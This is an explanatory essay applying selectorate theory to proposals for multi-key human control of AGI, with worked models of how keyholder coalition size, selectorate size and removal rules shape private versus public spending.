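# Selectorate theory and the incentives of a small group controlling AGI

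## Winning coalitions and the question of who controls AGI

Selectorate theory, from political science, describes how the number of supporters a leader needs shapes what the leader does with power. A leader who depends on a few people can keep them loyal with rewards that go only to them. A leader who depends on a great many has too little to reward each of them this way, and does better by providing things that benefit everybody. The theory was developed mainly to explain governments, but it also bears on the governance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do, at least as well as they do. Several researchers have proposed that no single person or country should command such a system. If five or nine people had to agree on how to use it, selectorate theory can help us think about whom it would serve.

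Little published work connects selectorate theory with the control of AGI. Political scientists have tested the theory mostly on states, and designers of schemes for sharing control of AGI seldom use its terms. Any claim about what the theory implies for a group controlling AGI is therefore an inference, and it holds only to the extent that the parts of the model correspond to parts of the scheme.

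### The theory and its terms

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Alastair Smith set out the model in an article, *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (2002), and at greater length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Earlier work had mostly compared democracies with one another or studied the leadership of dictatorships. To cover these systems and monarchies in a single model, they replaced the usual labels with two numbers, conceding in the book that they "sacrifice detail and precision" for simplicity. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith retold the theory for general readers in *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), arguing that governments differ only in how many essential supporters a leader has. Scholars dispute the evidence. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2008) object that the 2003 book's statistical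 method biases its results.

The model sorts people into three nested groups. The residents (N) are everyone who lives under the leader's rule. The selectorate (S) consists of the residents who have a say in choosing the leader and could become one of the leader's essential supporters. The winning coalition (W) consists of the supporters the leader needs to stay in power. Each letter also stands for the number of people in the group. *The Dictator's Handbook* calls members of the selectorate "interchangeables" and members of the coalition "essentials".

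In a democracy such as Britain, the selectorate is the electorate. With two parties, the winning coalition can be as small as roughly a quarter of the voters, because a prime minister needs about half the members of parliament, and each of those needs about half the votes in one constituency. In the Soviet Union, the coalition was a small circle of senior officials and commanders, but Stalin could fill it from a huge pool because the Communists had abolished the aristocracy that once monopolised high office. Nikita Khrushchev, the son of peasants, came from that pool.

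Companies have the same structure, with shareholders as the selectorate and the chief executive as the leader. The website Farnam Street counts a handful of board members and senior managers as the winning coalition, while Sean Goedecke, applying the *Handbook* to technology companies, counts the board. The two readings give different values of W for the same firm, and an outsider can't easily tell which is right.

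A leader holds a coalition together with two kinds of reward. Public goods (x), such as national defence, the rule of law and secure property, reach everyone in society, whether or not they support the leader. Private goods (z), such as monopolies, bribes and government contracts, can be given to some people and withheld from others. Most real policies mix the two. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues cite an example from Robert Bates's work on African agriculture. State marketing boards bought all farmers' crops at a fixed low price, and governments then handed out cheap loans, fertiliser and seed to keep production up. A higher price would have helped every farmer, but subsidies let governments choose which farmers to help.

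Coalition size matters because each supporter's share of a private good shrinks as the coalition grows, while a public good keeps its value to each supporter. A fund that would make ten supporters rich would give ten thousand very little each, but a clean water supply is worth as much to each supporter in either case.

### What the theory assumes about leaders and supporters

Selectorate theory assumes that leaders want to stay in power, whether they are reformers or thieves, because they must hold office before they can achieve anything else in politics. It also assumes that nobody rules alone, since even a dictator needs others to command troops and collect taxes. Finally, it assumes that supporters leave for a better offer. In each round of the model, a challenger proposes a rival coalition and a rival mix of goods, and the leader survives by giving coalition members just enough that they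 do not gain by defecting.

The challenger can promise lavish rewards today, but he cannot credibly promise anyone a lasting place in his coalition, because once in office he will prefer the people who turn out to be closest to him. In the model, a defector's chance of such a place is W/S. When that fraction is small, supporters are reluctant to defect. This reluctance, called the loyalty norm, allows a leader to keep the coalition without spending the whole budget. The money left over is the leader's discretionary resources.

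In *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, Zeilberger (2024) describes a leader whose first priority is survival and whose second is as large a discretionary fund as possible. The model doesn't specify how the leader uses that fund. In a Harvard talk on the theory, published by the university's Growth Lab as *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita said that a leader might spend it on civic-minded projects or prefer to put it in a Swiss bank account.

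The theory thus predicts a ruler's incentives, not his character. Its best-known illustration is Leopold II, who reigned in Belgium while the country widened the suffrage, restricted child labour and gave workers the right to strike. In the same years he ruled the Congo through a mercenary force that used forced labour, mutilation and murder to extract rubber. He depended on many people in Belgium but on few in the Congo. The two cases also differed in other ways, since the Congo was a distant colony and Europeans of the time did not regard its people as equals. The comparison therefore shows that a ruler's personality need not determine how he governs, but it does not show that coalition size caused the difference.

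### AGI and the case for several keys

Unlike most earlier technologies, AGI would supply labour. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a proposal from a research organisation, defines AGI as a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than humans, including experts. Large undertakings have always needed large numbers of willing people. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by a careers-advice charity, puts the peak workforce of the Manhattan Project at 130,000 and that of Amazon at 1.5 million. A small group with an AI workforce could attempt projects on this scale without persuading anyone to take part, and might even seize a government. Neither organisation treats that outcome as certain. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) allows that competitors may soon catch up and little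 may change, but also that the first successful project could effectively become a world government.

Proposals for multi-key control respond to the second possibility. They would require a set number of people, called keyholders, to consent before anyone could use AGI or change its instructions. This requirement could be legal or technical. A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights, and nobody can run it while the weights are encrypted. Cryptographers can split the decryption key into shares so that, say, any six of nine rebuild it and any five reveal nothing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips that would encrypt the weights during training. Researchers could train and test a model on these chips, but could not run it outside an authorised environment until an oversight body granted a key. A stricter version would require several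 parties to authorise the release together. The paper acknowledges that this method controls only when a model leaves the secured environment and does nothing to stop misuse inside it.

Law can also supply a key. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recommends that a hypothetical project run by the US government have a board of technical experts, empowered by Congress to approve or refuse the most important decisions, such as training a new model or expanding what a system may do. A legal key restrains only people who obey the law, whereas an encrypted file restrains everyone until someone unlocks it.

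Forethought's proposal is the most detailed scheme for dividing control among several key holders. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Each would hold part of the encrypted weights, and at least two-thirds of them (six) would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the whole. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches for the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. The purpose is to stop the United States from taking full control of those data centres once AGI exists, and more generally to reduce the risk of a world dictatorship.

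Forethought gives two reasons for expecting a group to be safer than one country. First, each member fears losing power to the others and so demands checks. Second, few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want this than a leader picked at random. Both reasons concern whether somebody seizes control. Selectorate theory addresses a different part of the problem, which is how a group that keeps control would divide the benefits. Forethought calls the note work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong, but they are concrete enough to compare with the model.

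### Who is the winning coalition?

Keyholders form the winning coalition only if a leader who loses their support loses power. In that case, five necessary keyholders make W equal to five. Holding a key can mean approving uses of AGI, choosing or removing the person in charge, or receiving the benefits. A scheme may give these roles to different people, as Forethought's does.

| Role | Who has it in Forethought's proposal | Rule |
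|---|---|---|
| Approving access to the weights | The nine founding countries | Two-thirds of them must agree |
| Governing the project | Member countries, with votes in proportion to their equity; the United States has 52% | A simple majority for most decisions; for major ones, two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders |
| Receiving benefits | Members, companies that buy equity, and non-member countries that follow the rules | Profits in proportion to investment, with 10% of equity reserved for countries in good standing |

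Forethought's list of major decisions does not include appointing a chief executive. If a simple majority could make that appointment, the American government could install and dismiss the executive on its own. The executive's winning coalition would then consist of one government, even though nine countries would hold keys. This case also fits poorly with the model's simplifying assumption that every member of the selectorate carries equal weight.

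A keyholder who can refuse a use of AGI but cannot remove the leader can still ask for a favour in return for consent, and the leader may well grant it. The two of them settle the size of that favour by bargaining. In selectorate theory, by contrast, how much a leader must give supporters depends on a rival who stands ready to offer them more, and a veto does not create such a rival. Receiving benefits is even weaker evidence than a veto that someone belongs to the winning coalition. A country that gets a share of the profits merely for following the rules has no leverage over the project's leadership. In the model's terms, it is a resident who enjoys whatever the leader provides.

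The selectorate needs the same care. Suppose a leader needs five keyholders. If the law reserves keys for nine named officials, S is nine, and a supporter who backs a challenger has a better than even chance of a place in the next coalition. If the leader may give keys to any of a thousand officials, S is a thousand and the chance is one in two hundred. Supporters have a much weaker bargaining position in the second case, even though the number of keys is the same.

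Deciding who counts as a resident is harder for AGI than for a state. A new medicine that every American could obtain would be a public good if the society in question is the United States, but a reward for a favoured group if it is the whole world. Keyholders that are governments add a further difficulty, because each has its own winning coalition at home. A company founder with a key may answer to nobody, while a Dutch minister with the same key answers to a parliament and, through it, to millions of voters.

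This analysis assumes that there is a leader. An executive who runs the AGI project and whom the keyholders can replace fits the model well, because there is an incumbent, possible challengers, and supporters who stay loyal in exchange for rewards. The model does not fit five equal keyholders who run the project themselves. None of them is rewarding the others for support to stay in office, so there is no loyalty norm and no discretionary fund for a leader to keep. They only decide, as a group, how much to take for themselves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point to a model of this situation by Martin McGuire and Mancur Olson, which examines the best policies for a ruling group that faces no challenger. In that model too, more inclusive groups provide more public goods and take less for themselves, so the effect of group size does not depend entirely on having a leader.

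A few people can gain control of a council without any change to its formal votes. In an invented scenario from 80,000 Hours, a nine-seat council controls all American AI development. A company called Apex holds three of the seats and supplies the AI systems that advise the council. Within a few years, executives from Apex and a second company control what the other members read and which proposals reach them. Each seat still has its vote, but the executives can now manufacture the other members' consent. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a critical assessment of selectorate theory, questions whether the selectorate and the winning coalition are useful concepts in real autocracies where formal rules for transferring power are absent or have no effect. For an AGI project, a list of keyholders is therefore at most a first guess at W.

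## How coalition size divides spending between private rewards and public goods

In selectorate theory, how a leader divides her spending between private rewards and public goods depends on W, the number of supporters she needs to stay in power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give the example of a leader with $1,000, who could spend it all on a public good worth $20 to each person in society. If she needs ten supporters, she can instead pay each of them $100, which they prefer to the public good. If she needs a hundred, the payment falls to $10 each, so they prefer the public good.

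The preference switches at fifty supporters, when each supporter's share of the $1,000 is worth $20, the same as the public good is worth to each person. Each supporter takes the larger benefit whatever the size of the group, so a hundred supporters are no more public-spirited than ten. Losses to everyone else don't affect the choice. In a society of 1,000 people, the public good would be worth $20,000 in total, and ten supporters would still take the $1,000.

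### The spending problem

The example allows only two choices, but most leaders can buy some of each kind of good. Let V(x, z) be the benefit that a coalition member gets from x units of public goods and z units of private goods. A unit of public goods costs p. A unit of private goods for every member costs W, because the leader has to buy one for each of them. If she spends m in total, her problem is to

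maximise V(x, z) subject to px + Wz = m.

The amount m that a leader must spend on her coalition depends on how easily a challenger could lure supporters away. Whatever that amount is, even a selfish leader wants to spend it on the mix of private rewards and public goods that the coalition values most. Her rival can offer the coalition the best mix available to him, so if she chose a worse one, she would have to spend more to keep its support, and the extra would come out of her own discretionary resources.

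The model assumes that V rises with both goods but that each further unit adds less than the one before. At the best mix,

(marginal benefit of x) / p = (marginal benefit of z) / W,

where the marginal benefit is what one more unit adds to a member's benefit. Each side of the equation measures what a member gains from the last dollar spent on that kind of good. If the last dollar of public goods did more for members than the last dollar of private goods, the leader could move a dollar from private to public goods and please every supporter at no extra cost. She would keep doing so until the two sides were equal.

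*Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) describes coalition size as the implicit price of private goods, because W appears in the equation where a price would. Giving each member one more unit of private goods costs 5 in a coalition of five and 5,000 in a coalition of five thousand, while the price of a public good stays the same. As the coalition grows, private goods become relatively more expensive, and the leader buys relatively less of them. In the 2002 model, the ratio of public to private goods therefore rises with W, provided that the leader needs no more than about half of the selectorate.

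In laboratory experiments, leaders broadly behave as selectorate theory predicts. In *Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory* (Bausch 2015), leaders won money in a game between groups, distributed it within their own group, and then stood for re-selection. Those who needed many supporters relied heavily on public goods, while those who needed few were more likely to reward particular people. In a companion study, *An Experimental Test of Selectorate Theory* (2014), leaders under democratic rules invested more in public goods and earned less themselves than leaders under autocratic rules. Because the experimenter set the rules, differences in history or wealth between real democracies and autocracies cannot explain these results. The experiments do not show whether the same incentives would prevail when control of a country is at stake.

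### A worked example

Calculating the split requires a specific benefit function. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use V = √x + √z. We derive the closed form below by applying this function to the published spending problem.

One more unit of public goods adds 1/(2√x) to a member's benefit, and one more unit of private goods adds 1/(2√z). Substituting these into the condition for the best mix gives

1/(2p√x) = 1/(2W√z), so W√z = p√x, and z = (p/W)²x.

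Spending on private goods is Wz, which now equals (p/W) × px. In other words, the leader spends p/W dollars on private goods for every dollar she spends on public ones. Adding the two together gives m = px(1 + p/W), and so

public share of spending = px/m = W/(W + p).

The split between private rewards and public goods does not depend on total spending. A leader who spends 400 and a leader who spends 1,000 divide the money in the same proportions if their coalitions are the same size. The table sets p at 100 and m at 1,000, which are illustrative values, as in the other worked examples. An outsider is anyone who receives the public goods but no private rewards.

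| Coalition size (W) | Public share of spending | Public goods (x) | Private goods per member (z) | Benefit to a member | Benefit to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8% | 0.48 | 190.5 | 14.5 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 33% | 3.33 | 13.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| 5,000 | 98% | 9.80 | 0.004 | 3.2 | 3.1 |

A coalition member is about 21 times as well off as an outsider when the coalition has five supporters, but only 2% better off when it has 5,000. Each member also benefits less from the same budget as the coalition grows, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues prove for their general model.

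Bueno de Mesquita and Smith chose square roots to simplify the mathematics, not because they had measured anyone's tastes, and the percentages depend heavily on that choice. Suppose instead that V is ln(1 + x) + ln(1 + z), where ln is the natural logarithm. This function also meets the model's assumptions, but the value of extra private goods falls much faster, so a small coalition no longer spends nearly everything on private rewards. With the same budget and prices, a coalition of five would spend 45% on public goods, and a coalition of fifty 47.5%. The ratio of public to private goods still rises with W, as the theory requires. The theory therefore supports the direction of the effect much better than any particular percentage.

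### A handful of keyholders

Suppose that the people who hold the keys to an AGI system are the winning coalition of the executive who runs it. The private goods might be control of new companies or exclusive use of the system's advice, and the public goods might be freely available medical discoveries. With square-root benefits and p = 100, raising the number of necessary keyholders from five to nine raises the share of spending that goes to public goods from 4.8% to 8.3%. Each added keyholder raises the share by less than one percentage point, and it reaches half only when there are 100 keyholders.

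Early additions matter more in proportional terms, since going from five keyholders to ten nearly doubles spending on public goods. Outsiders would notice the improvement, but most of the money would still go to the ten keyholders. There may be good reasons to add a few keys, such as making a seizure of power harder, but changing what the executive has an incentive to buy takes a coalition whose size is comparable to p.

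The price of a unit of public goods, p, depends on the goods in question. Since a unit of private goods for one person costs 1, p is also the number of people to whom the leader could give one such unit for the same money. A coalition of five would spend half its budget on public goods if p were 5, but a coalition of 5,000 would spend only 0.5% if p were a million. The number of keyholders is therefore of little use in predicting the split without knowing what the AGI could provide and at what cost, and AGI might itself lower that cost.

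### A council that spends everything on itself

The same formula applies to a group without a leader. Suppose that W equal keyholders run the project as a council, control the whole budget R, and maximize their own benefit while sharing private goods equally. Each member's benefit is again √x + √z, and the budget is px + Wz = R. This is the leader's problem with R in place of m. The public share is still W/(W + p) because it doesn't depend on total spending. A council of five with a budget of 1,000 spends about 48 on public goods and about 190 on private goods for each member.

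Such a council has a reason to stay small. If the five admit a sixth member on equal terms, each existing member's benefit falls from 14.5 to 13.3, while outsiders gain slightly. Nothing in this simple case offsets the loss, because the council has no leader whom a larger coalition could force to spend more.

Members of a real council must agree how to divide the budget, and bargaining can produce a worse result. Volden and Wiseman (2007), in *Bargaining in Legislatures over Particularistic and Collective Goods*, model a legislature with no permanent leader. A randomly chosen member proposes how to divide a fixed budget between a collective good and payments to individuals. If a majority accepts, the game ends. If not, the budget loses some of its value and a new random draw picks the next proposer. Benefits rise linearly with spending, so the outcome depends on how much a dollar of private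 payment is worth to its recipient compared with what a dollar of collective spending is worth to each member.

In a group of five members with a discount factor of 0.9, each failed proposal reduces the budget's value by a tenth. Under Volden and Wiseman's formulas, the proposer puts the whole budget into the collective good if a dollar of private spending is worth less to its recipient than a dollar of collective spending is to each member. If the private dollar is worth between 1 and 1.875 times as much, the proposer spends just enough on the collective good to win everyone's vote and keeps the rest. Above 1.875, the proposer keeps 64% of the budget, pays 18% to each of two colleagues, and spends nothing on the collective good. Yet the five members together would gain more from the collective good until the private dollar was worth five times as much.

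In this bargaining model, a group can spend less on a collective good because its members value it more. When a dollar of private spending is worth 1.5 times as much to members as a dollar of collective spending, the proposer in a group of five puts 73% of the budget into the collective good. When the ratio falls to 1.2, she puts in 68%. Members who care more about the collective good have less to gain from rejecting her offer in the hope of making the next proposal themselves, so she can win their votes with less. A larger group doesn't always spend more on the collective good. A group of nine funds it at ratios up to 2.33, but at 1.5 gives it 60% of the budget, compared with 73% in the group of five. For a council of AGI keyholders, the right to draft proposals could matter as much as the number of votes.

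### Leaders who keep a surplus

The 2002 model applies the same condition to a leader who keeps part of the budget. She chooses the cheapest mix of private and public goods that will keep her supporters this round, taking the rewards of later rounds as given. Zeilberger derives a different condition, in which the leader's choice also sets what supporters expect in later rounds. Private goods then have an additional advantage for her, because a defector risks losing them but not public goods, so providing them gives supporters more to lose by defecting.

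Zeilberger's version multiplies the marginal benefit of public goods by (1 − δ)S/(S − δW), where δ is the weight that supporters give to the next round relative to this one. With δ = 0.9 and a selectorate far larger than the coalition, this factor is about one tenth. Under square-root benefits, the public share for a coalition of five then drops from 4.8% to about 0.05%. The public share still rises with coalition size, but a coalition has to be much larger to reach a given share. The simple formula may therefore overstate public spending by a leader who can make lasting promises to her circle. It is still right for a council that spends its entire budget, since the council doesn't need to buy loyalty.

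### Simplifications that affect the result

The model assumes that all coalition members are equals, have identical tastes and receive the same amount of private goods. Keyholders may differ in all three respects. One who could halt the project alone might extract far more than one who is easy to replace, and one who cares strongly about global health might accept a vaccine programme as a reward. An average would hide these differences. If one member receives most of the private goods, W overstates the effective number of people the leader rewards, and the spending may resemble that of a smaller coalition.

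The total budget is also fixed, so public goods cannot raise revenue. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith relax this assumption, because healthy, informed and mobile citizens produce more and so pay more tax. Suppose a unit of public goods costs 100 but brings in 60 of new revenue. The net price is then 40, and a coalition of five buys 2.8 units instead of 0.5. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) reaches a similar conclusion about a bandit leader who gains secure control of a territory. Because he takes a share of its output, he limits his theft and pays for public goods. A small coalition may therefore provide many public goods to outsiders when it profits from their work.

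Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues treat a mixed policy as a bundle of private rewards and public goods. National defence protects everybody, but it also enriches contractors, whose profit depends on whether the government invites open bids or gives the work to its friends. An AGI project that developed a vaccine could publish the formula or grant one keyholder's company a monopoly on making it. Either choice would appear in the accounts as spending on medicine, so a budget line is a poor guide to how much of the benefit is public.

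A more serious difficulty is that some goods are neither private nor public. Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, argue that the theory's core assumptions do not clearly imply that leaders of more inclusive regimes will rely on public goods. They attribute that prediction to particular modelling choices, and think such leaders may be more likely to provide club goods, such as a private swimming pool, which everyone in a group can share but outsiders cannot.

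A leader can avoid the rising cost of private rewards by providing club goods, which members share and outsiders can't use. If a shared service costs 60 a unit for coalition members only and 100 for everyone, a leader with 5,000 supporters will choose the cheaper one, and outsiders will get nothing from it. AI services can easily be club goods because a provider can restrict access by account or by country. A coalition of governments could give all their citizens access to AGI and deny it to the rest of the world. Enlarging the coalition would then extend the benefits to many more people, but not to anyone outside the club.

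## Why supporters stay loyal, and how removal rules change the result

A leader has to decide how much to spend on her coalition before she splits that spending between private and public goods. She can often spend very little because of the loyalty norm, which is her supporters' reluctance to leave for a rival who may later drop them.

### One round of the game

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model politics as a game that repeats forever. In each round the leader has resources R. She names a coalition, offers its members a package of public and private goods that uses m of those resources, and keeps the remaining R − m. A challenger then names his own coalition and makes a rival offer. The members of the selectorate choose between the two offers simultaneously, and the winner delivers the promised package for that round. A defeated candidate leaves the game permanently, so the challenger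 does best by offering all of R.

The leader is removed only if fewer than W members of her coalition stay with her and at least W members of the challenger's coalition choose him. Her coalition has exactly W members, so one desertion meets the first condition. The challenger therefore needs to win over only one supporter who has private goods to lose, and he picks the member of her coalition least attached to her. He fills his other W − 1 places with people outside her coalition, who join him readily because they get no private goods from her.

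In the model, each member of the selectorate has an "affinity" for each candidate, based on anything from friendship to shared ideology. Everyone knows the affinities for the sitting leader, but those for the challenger become known only after he takes office and rebuilds his coalition around the people closest to him. The model assumes that these affinities are distributed randomly across the selectorate, so a defector's chance of a lasting place in the new coalition is W/S.

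Leaders do drop people who helped them to power. Fidel Castro appointed 21 ministers after his victory in 1959, and six had gone by the end of 1960, according to *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026). The incumbent in the 2002 game, by contrast, has already chosen the supporters she prefers and has no reason to replace them, so they expect to keep receiving private goods.

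### What it costs to keep a coalition

Let v(m) be the benefit to a coalition member when the leader spends m on the best mix of goods, and let u(m) be the benefit to someone outside the coalition, who gets only the public goods. The leader survives if staying with her is worth at least as much to a supporter as one round of the challenger's best offer followed by an uncertain place in his coalition:

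v(m)/(1 − δ) ≥ v(R) + [δ/(1 − δ)] × [(W/S)·v(m) + (1 − W/S)·u(m)].

The left side is the value of receiving v(m) in every round, with each round counting δ times as much as the one before. On the right, the defector gets v(R) once. In later rounds the challenger behaves as any incumbent does and spends only m, and the defector shares in the private goods with probability W/S. The leader spends just enough to make the two sides equal. Multiplying through by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives the condition as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues state it, apart from a small term for affinity:

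(1 − δW/S)·v(m) − (1 − δ)·v(R) − δ(1 − W/S)·u(m) = 0.

To get a number for m, we need a particular benefit function. The following solution is worked out here, not taken from the paper, and uses V = √x + √z with negligible affinities. A leader who devotes the share W/(W + p) of her spending to public goods buys x = mW/[p(W + p)] and z = mp/[W(W + p)]. Putting these into the benefit function gives

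v(m) = √m × √[(W + p)/(pW)] and u(m) = v(m) × W/(W + p).

Both benefits are proportional to √m, so the common factor cancels when they go into the survival condition, leaving

√(m/R) = (1 − δ) / (1 − δ[W/S + (1 − W/S)·W/(W + p)]).

The expression in square brackets is the fraction of a loyal supporter's future benefit that a defector can expect to keep. With probability W/S the defector keeps all of it. Otherwise the defector keeps only the public goods, which make up W/(W + p) of a member's benefit. If the fraction is close to one, supporters lose little by defecting, and the leader must spend nearly the whole budget to keep them loyal. If it is close to zero, she needs to spend only (1 − δ)² of the budget, or 1% when δ is 0.9.

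Suppose a leader needs five supporters from a selectorate of nine, with R = 1,000, p = 100 and δ = 0.9. She spends 43, or 4.3% of the budget, and each supporter gets a benefit of 3.0 per round, worth 30.1 over the whole future. A defector would get 14.5 at once but could expect only 15.6 from all later rounds, for the same total of 30.1. If the selectorate instead has a thousand members, the later rounds are worth only 0.7 to a defector, so the leader can keep her coalition by spending 11, or 1.1% of the budget.

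| Supporters needed (W) | Selectorate (S) | Defector's chance of a lasting place (W/S) | Share of budget the leader spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 56% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 20 | 25% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 5% | 2.2% |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 50% | 84% |

A defector has roughly even odds of a lasting place whether the leader needs five supporters out of nine or 5,000 out of 10,000, yet the leader who needs 5,000 has to spend about twenty times as large a share of her budget. Her supporters receive mostly public goods, which they would still enjoy under another leader. The loyalty norm thus depends on both how likely a supporter is to be excluded and how much they would lose if they were. A small coalition raises both for a defector, which is why small-coalition leaders in the model keep so much for themselves.

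With the logarithmic benefit function from the previous section, the leader of five would instead spend 1.3% of the budget when S is nine and 0.45% when S is 1,000. She would still pay supporters about three times as much when the selectorate is small.

### Named keyholders and open pools

If an AGI project's executive needs five keyholders to stay in command, she spends less when the pool of eligible people is larger. Nine named keyholders whom she cannot replace cost her about four times as much as five people chosen from a thousand eligible officials. Widening the pool from nine to twenty cuts her spending by more than half, and widening it from twenty to a thousand saves her comparatively little.

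Listing nine job titles in a charter does not by itself limit the selectorate to nine people. If the commander can dismiss the head of a safety agency and appoint a friend, the selectorate includes everyone she might appoint to that post, and the current head knows this. A rule that denies both the commander and her successor control over appointments protects a keyholder's bargaining position.

Secure keyholders can make a commander spend more to keep their support, but the gain goes mainly to the keyholders themselves. Of the 43 that a commander spends with a coalition of five from a pool of nine, about 2 buys public goods, compared with 0.5 when the pool is a thousand. In both cases she keeps more than 95% of the budget, and what the rest of society gets depends far more on what she does with that money than on how she pays her coalition.

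### Patience and the passage of time

The incumbent can pay supporters less when they give more weight to the future, even though patience usually helps people cooperate in repeated games. This is because she can guarantee them private goods in the future and the challenger cannot. His only advantage is that he can offer the whole budget now. With five supporters out of nine, the leader spends 49% of the budget if the discount factor δ is 0.5, 4.3% if it is 0.9, and about 0.05% if it is 0.99.

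This result holds only if the challenger has just one round's budget to offer and cannot make binding promises. A challenger for control of an AGI project might escape both limits. He could transfer shares in a valuable company on his first day, and courts would protect the new owners even after he no longer wanted their support. He could also give defectors cryptographic keys that he could not revoke. If he could guarantee defectors everything that loyal supporters receive, the fraction in square brackets would equal one, and the incumbent would have to spend her entire budget to match him. Technical devices that make promises binding could therefore weaken the loyalty norm, making a commander easier to overthrow.

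The 2002 model also assumes that a new leader learns at once whom she likes. Melnick and colleagues, two of whom helped create the original theory, replace this assumption with slow learning. Supporters try to please the leader, who reassures them all until she drops one. In each round she identifies and replaces some of the people she would rather not have. Suppose she would want to keep half of her first coalition and has a one in five chance per round of spotting each of the others. A supporter's risk of replacement is then 10% in the first round and about 2% after ten rounds. Early on, even the incumbent can't offer much security, so she has to offer large rewards. As her coalition becomes more loyal, she cuts its rewards.

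Melnick and colleagues test this account on 165 countries between 1970 and 2019, controlling for coalition size. As a leader's time in office grows, total rewards and public goods fall, and private goods take a larger share. The effect is small, with total rewards dropping by about 13% of a standard deviation between a leader's first and tenth years. When the researchers compare each leader only with herself over time, most of the results keep their direction but lose statistical significance. The average leader lasts only about four years, which makes changes within one leader's tenure hard to detect, but the evidence for such changes is still weaker than the main result. If rewards do decline during a leader's tenure, keyholders have the most leverage over a new commander, and have good reason to settle the limits on her power before she learns whom she can trust.

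### Supporters with power of their own

All these calculations use W/S as the defector's chance of a lasting place, which makes sense only if a new leader is equally likely to choose any member of the selectorate. Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, a later version of *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, object that the model treats coalition members as fully interchangeable with everyone else in the selectorate. Nine keyholders who have worked together for years will know who is friendly with whom, so a challenger's closest ally on the council has a much better chance than five in nine, while his old enemy has a much worse one.

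The political scientist Jessica Weeks raises a related objection, that members of small coalitions often have power of their own, through seniority, competence or an independent base of support, and keep it when the ruler falls. Soviet officials had little such power under Stalin, who controlled the secret police and could dismiss or kill them as he chose. After his death the party placed the police under collective control, and when Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, nearly all the top officials kept their posts. The Argentine junta that governed from 1976 to 1983 ousted three of its own leaders. Insiders in the junta and in the Soviet Union after Stalin did not have to expect their careers to end when the leader fell.

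Weeks's objection changes the survival condition by replacing W/S with r, a supporter's own chance of keeping the same rewards under a new leader. If each of the five supporters has an r of 0.9, the leader must spend 29% of her budget to keep them loyal, compared with 4.3% when r is 5/9. At r = 1 she must spend all of it. A small coalition can therefore be expensive to keep loyal if its members can survive without the leader.

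In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Weeks compares dictatorships in which insiders can hold the ruler to account with personalist ones, in which no group can, and finds that civilian regimes with powerful elites are no more belligerent overall than democracies. The finding concerns starting wars rather than sharing out money, but it shows that regimes with few essential supporters can behave very differently from one another. *Dominant Party Rule, Elections, and Cabinet Instability in African Autocracies* uses records of ministers under 94 leaders in 37 countries to argue that personalist rulers can reshuffle their cabinets more arbitrarily than leaders of dominant parties. This arbitrary power makes W/S a reasonable guide to a minister's prospects.

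Weeks's objection applies to AGI keyholders whose positions don't depend on the commander, such as a government that holds its key by treaty, a judge with life tenure, or a company whose chips the project needs. It hardly applies to the project's own employees, or to officials whom the commander picked and can dismiss. Haile Selassie, the emperor of Ethiopia, raised many of his most trusted ministers from obscurity, and they stood to lose their power and status if he fell. A commander free to choose her keyholders would have good reason to pick people who depend on her in the same way.

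Even a permanent key does not guarantee a permanent share of the rewards. The Dutch government might hold one of nine keys under every commander and still be left out each time a new commander chose which five keyholders to reward. It would lose nothing from a change of commander only if its benefits came with the key, for instance as a fixed share of profits written into the treaty.

Keyholders' independent power may still be useless if they can't act together. The 2002 model assumes that each person chooses as though that choice could decide the outcome, and that nobody punishes a defector whose side loses. Real conspirators worry about whether enough others will join them and what will happen to them if they fail. The men who removed Khrushchev waited until they were sure of the KGB, the Soviet security service, and of majorities in the party's leading bodies. If Khrushchev had controlled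 the KGB, the same officials with the same seats might never have dared to discuss removing him.

### When removal takes more than half

In the 2002 model, raising the threshold for removing a leader above half the selectorate makes her answer to fewer people. A challenger needs W supporters to take over, so the leader can defeat him by keeping S − W + 1 people from joining him. If seven of nine keyholders must agree on a replacement, the leader stays as long as three remain loyal, because the challenger can then recruit only six.

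Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call this the blocking equilibrium. In the ordinary case, the holding equilibrium, the leader keeps W supporters. The holding equilibrium applies when W is at most (S + 1)/2, which is five for nine keyholders. Above that point, each increase in W shrinks the group she has to satisfy, and the usual predictions reverse. She spends less in total, and a larger share of it goes to private rewards.

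The cost of blocking follows from the same reasoning as before. Write B for S − W + 1. The leader now pays B people, but the challenger still has to spread his offer over W. With square-root benefits, the solution worked out here becomes

√(m/R) = √[B(W + p)/(W(B + p))] × (1 − δ) / (1 − δ[B/S + (1 − B/S)·B/(B + p)]).

| Keyholders who must back a replacement (of 9) | Loyal keyholders the leader needs | Share of budget she spends | Part of that spending on public goods |
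|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| 7 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| 9 | 1 | 0.15% | 1.0% |

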